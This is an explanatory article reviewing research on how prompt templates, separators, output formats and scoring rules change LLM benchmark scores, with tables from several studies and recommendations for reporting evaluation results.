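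With the Direct method, Llama 2 70B averages 83% accuracy on SST-2 across single templates, and an ensemble of five templates reaches 95%. Someone who writes a single reasonable prompt should expect about 83%, give or take 14 points. The 95% applies to a developer who is willing to run five prompts for every review. Publishing only the 95% would overstate what most users will get and hide the sensitivity the ensemble was meant to address.

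A score from one prompt can understate or overstate a model's performance. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare the texts' meanings. It compares the models' published scores on MTEB, a standard benchmark, with their scores from many alternative prompts. The BGE models' published scores on three tasks were near the bottom of their ranges, while Qwen3's published score on MIRACL, a search task, was near the top.

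Sadrieh and Štefánik also show the variation by reporting the average, best and worst template scores for each method. A tester who has run five templates for an ensemble can publish the five separate accuracies beside the ensemble's without running the model again.

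## Is the fault in the models or in the scoring, and what follows for measuring capabilities?

Part of the instability comes from how testers score a model's answers. Andong Hua, Kenan Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that this is the main cause. They name the study by Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin among those that relied on probability ranking or on rigid matching of written answers. Either method can mark a model wrong for putting the right answer in an unexpected form.

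Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of reply. The researchers scored the open models on these three benchmarks in two ways, by probability ranking and by having an LLM judge, a second language model, compare the model's written answer with the correct one.

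On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under probability ranking, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing gives 25%, so a tester who tried only the worst template would have concluded that the model could not answer the questions. With the judge, the same model averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to half a point.

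The ranking of the models became steadier too. Hua and colleagues ranked them under each template and compared every pair of rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average 0.

| Benchmark | Probability ranking, four open models | LLM judge, same four | LLM judge, all seven |
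|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison, and its results are weaker on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means that two templates typically disagree by about two such swaps. The last column is higher probably because the commercial models are clearly stronger, which keeps part of the ranking the same across templates.

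Three students checked the judge by marking one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, 10,800 judgments in total. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template.

On GPQA Diamond that figure was only 52%. For nearly half of these questions, at least one change of template changed whether Gemma 2 answered correctly. Random sampling can't explain this because the model always wrote its most probable text. The overall score stays steady because the gains and losses roughly cancel. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is fair for the average but too strong for individual hard questions.

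### How far the objection reaches

Most of the models in the 2024 study were base models choosing among fixed labels. Hua and colleagues tested neither base models nor that kind of task, and their multiple-choice prompts had no demonstrations. One of their templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of "A" as the next word is a poor guide to its choice. The templates of Voronov and colleagues end where the label belongs, and the demonstrations show what sort of word should follow, so this mismatch should be much rarer there.

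Probability ranking can still misread a base model. Calibration corrects how the tester scores the model's probabilities and leaves the model unchanged. It doubled Falcon 40B's average on DBPedia, which supports Hua and colleagues. But the deviation there was still 12 points after calibration, so either the correction was incomplete or some of the instability is in the model.

Separately, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and found that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models, and larger models less sensitive than smaller ones. They split the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), into contributions from combinations of words in the question and options, and measured how much those contributions changed with the template. Most of the important contributions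 changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same. Such changes don't affect a test score, and the study did not measure accuracy, so testers can't use these results to estimate how much a template will lower a score.

The objection applies more strongly to the two instruction-tuned models in the 2024 study. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a deviation of 18 points on AG News, but it might well have named the right topic every time if allowed to write freely. Hua and colleagues also tested an older chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and scoring with the judge cut its deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised its average from 37% to 56%.

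Seleznyov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about probability ranking. For every model, ranking was more stable than written answers that had to match the expected text exactly. Gemma 2 9B's deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with ranking.

Both results can hold because they depend on how the scorer treats a written answer. Exact matching rejects "The answer is B" when the key contains only "B", whereas an LLM judge accepts it. Probability ranking avoids that problem by considering only the allowed labels, but it works poorly when the template leads the model to start its reply with something else. Seleznyov and colleagues kept the wording fixed and gave two demonstrations, which suits ranking well.

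The scorer doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a rule-based scorer that treats equivalent expressions as equal. The rank correlation was 0.96, the same as with the LLM judge. An LLM judge can also add noise. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the deviation was 2 points, compared with half a point when GPT-4o mini judged them.

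### When the scorer reads the wrong part

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show that a reasonable prompt and a reasonable scorer can be badly mismatched. They gave small open models five different prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply. Models asked to reason tend to start with words like "Let" or "First", so the scorer marked them wrong regardless of their final answer.

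The authors tried two repairs. In one, they searched the stored text for phrases such as "Final answer: B". In the other, they appended "Final answer:" to the text and had the model produce one more letter. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge in percent.

| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Reasoning, start of reply | Reasoning, text search | Reasoning, one more letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
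| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The original scorer cut accuracy by 72–88%. On average, the text search recovered 94% of the loss and the extra letter recovered 103%. Only the text search is pure rescoring, because the extra letter lets the model choose again. Qwen did worse with the text search because it sometimes repeated letters until it ran out of space, which made the search rule unreliable.

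Every model in the third column scored below 25%. A model that guesses will not score as low as 10% on 500 four-option questions, so a tester who sees a score that low should suspect the scoring before the model.

The authors also measured the spread in scores across the remaining four prompts for ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On SST-2, the spread ranged from 3 points for Qwen 2.5 3B to 92 for a 7B DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's worst score was therefore at most 8%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. It was trained to reason at length, but the scorer allowed only 32 tokens for the reply, so the model probably never reached an answer.

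Mistral 7B's 50-point spread is harder to explain away, since its worst score could have been close to guessing. The cause is unknown because Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored only the step-by-step prompt. One of the remaining prompts also added three demonstrations, so the spread reflects more than layout. On ARC-Challenge, seven of the ten models had spreads of about 10 points or less.

Model size did not correlate significantly with the spread on any of the five benchmarks, where correlations ran from −0.24 to 0.47. But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Qin and colleagues found that size helps, and in tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were much steadier than small models. Size probably helps when models differ greatly in size, but a tester can't rely on it when choosing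 between a 3B and a 7B model.

### One character between the examples

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates demonstrations. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, "&", "#" and "?". The table gives the resulting spread in percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
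|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 6 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 3 | 40 |

These are large effects for one character, but they depend heavily on the benchmark. The authors scored the open models by probability, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies here too. Few people would separate examples with a question mark, and the line break, the usual choice, was among the best separators on average.

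GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 46 points. Its API didn't provide the probabilities the authors needed, so they had it write its answers and used a search rule to extract the letters. The standard rule failed, so they rewrote it. GPT-4o scored 33% with the separator "?" and 49% with ":", but at least 61% with each of the other 28. The two low scores may be due to answers that the new rule missed.

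According to the abstract, changing the separator character can put any model in the lead. The MMLU results in the appendix support a weaker claim. When all three small models use the same separator, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B can lead only if the tester gives it a good separator and the other two models bad ones, which would not be a fair comparison.

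Naming the separator at the start of the prompt raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 50% to 64%, so some of the lost accuracy was recoverable without training. Su and colleagues describe this as a gain in robustness, but a higher average doesn't always bring a smaller spread. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 30% to 58% while its spread grew from 29 points to 46.

### When the wrong format is a real failure

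Whether a correct answer in the wrong form should count as correct depends on what the answer is for. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on the same questions in five formats, one of which required a bare JSON object, a standard format for passing data between programs. The index is the spread in scores across the five formats, averaged over seven tasks. It was 2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, 22 for Mistral 7B, 55 for Gemma 2 9B and 76 for Phi-4.

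Unreadable replies caused most of this. Phi-4 began 85% of its JSON replies with a code-block marker that the instructions had forbidden. Mehta's software could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Since an unreadable reply counts as wrong,

accuracy = share of replies the scorer can read × accuracy among those replies

and 0.7% is 2.8% times 25%. The score contains no information about whether the other 97% of the replies were right.

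If the tester wants to know whether Phi-4 can answer the questions, this is a scoring error. If a program has to use the reply and would crash on the extra marker, Phi-4 has failed at the job. Mehta recommends that developers in that position force valid output with software that restricts what the model can write, rather than rely on the prompt.

Some of the failures come from the test itself. Mehta limited every reply to 24 tokens, although one of the five formats asked for reasoning before the answer. The scoring also produces part of the strong correlation (0.83) that Mehta reports between readability and accuracy, because accuracy can never exceed the share of readable replies.

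Reading models' replies more accurately doesn't remove all the variation. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) converted replies to common labels before comparing them, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same answer. They measured how often a model gave its most common answer to a question. On factual questions, this was 94% when they reworded the instruction and 87% when they changed the layout. On questions about opinions and values, the figures were 89% and 74%.

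Changing the order of the options had a much larger effect, with only 49% consistency on factual questions. That figure may be too low, because the paper describes converting substituted labels but not reordered options. If the comparison used letters for reordered options, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent whenever that content moved to a different letter. The layout result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that roughly one factual answer in eight differs from the model's usual one for reasons other than mismatched labels.

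### What a score can establish

A score from a single template depends on the model, the template and the scorer, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Qwen 2.5 7B got 10% on ARC-Challenge with one scorer and 90% with another, although its reasoning was the same.

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. Bad layouts and strict scorers can easily hide what a model knows, but it is hard to see how a line break could give it the answers to 90% of a four-option test. A score can still be too high if the judge is too lenient, or if the tester tries many templates and publishes the best result. For example, if 30 templates all have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 57% on a 200-question test by luck alone.

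To show convincingly that a model lacks an ability, a tester needs to try several quite different templates, use a scorer that accepts any correct form of the answer, and read some of the replies. If the model still performs no better than guessing, and the replies are readable but wrong, the template is unlikely to be the cause.

Comparisons between models need similar care. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B averages 6 points more than Gemma 2 9B over the 30 separators that Su and colleagues tried, but Gemma scores higher when the separator is a line break. Llama 3.1 70B beats both by at least 12 points with every separator. A small gap measured with a single template may therefore not hold with others, though a large one can. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, make the same point about leaderboards where the top models have close scores. They cite a review of 445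 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Evaluators can compare two models more reliably by running both on the same templates and looking at the difference on each one. If one model wins by 3 points on every template, that is good evidence of a real gap, even if both models' scores vary by 15 points across templates. This method helps less when the models do well on different templates, as they often did in the 2024 study.

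### Typical and best-case performance

An average score over templates suits someone choosing a model for ordinary users, who will write their own prompts. Someone asking whether a model can do a task at all needs the model's best score, with a tuned template and generous scoring. The average would be misleading for that purpose, because a determined user can also search for a good prompt.

Llama 3.1 70B averaged 52% on CommonsenseQA over the 30 separators, with a low of 35% and a high of 75%. When Su and colleagues also named the separator in the prompt, the best score rose to 82%. The best score found in an experiment is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and more effort might raise it further.

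A company that can keep using one prompt template has less reason to care about average performance across templates, though it should test its template again when it changes models.

### What testers should publish

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the exact rule that turns a reply into a score alongside the prompt, and reporting the spread of scores across a fixed set of prompts. Mehta would also report the share of replies the scorer could parse, the length of the prompts, and a confidence interval for the spread or the lowest and highest scores. Kamal and colleagues advise reporting the effects of wording changes separately from those of layout changes, since a model can be stable under one but not the other.

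The readable share is particularly useful because it separates wrong answers from lost ones, which a single accuracy figure combines.

These recommendations come from tests with single questions and mostly short answers. Mehta cautions that code generation and tasks where a model uses tools over many turns may behave differently. In such tasks the template is only a small part of what the model reads, but a formatting error in an early step could spoil everything after it.

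Karmakar and Chatterjee also advise keeping the full text of every reply. They could run their own text search only because they had done so. From the scores alone, five models would have appeared to lose their knowledge of school science when prompted to reason about the questions.
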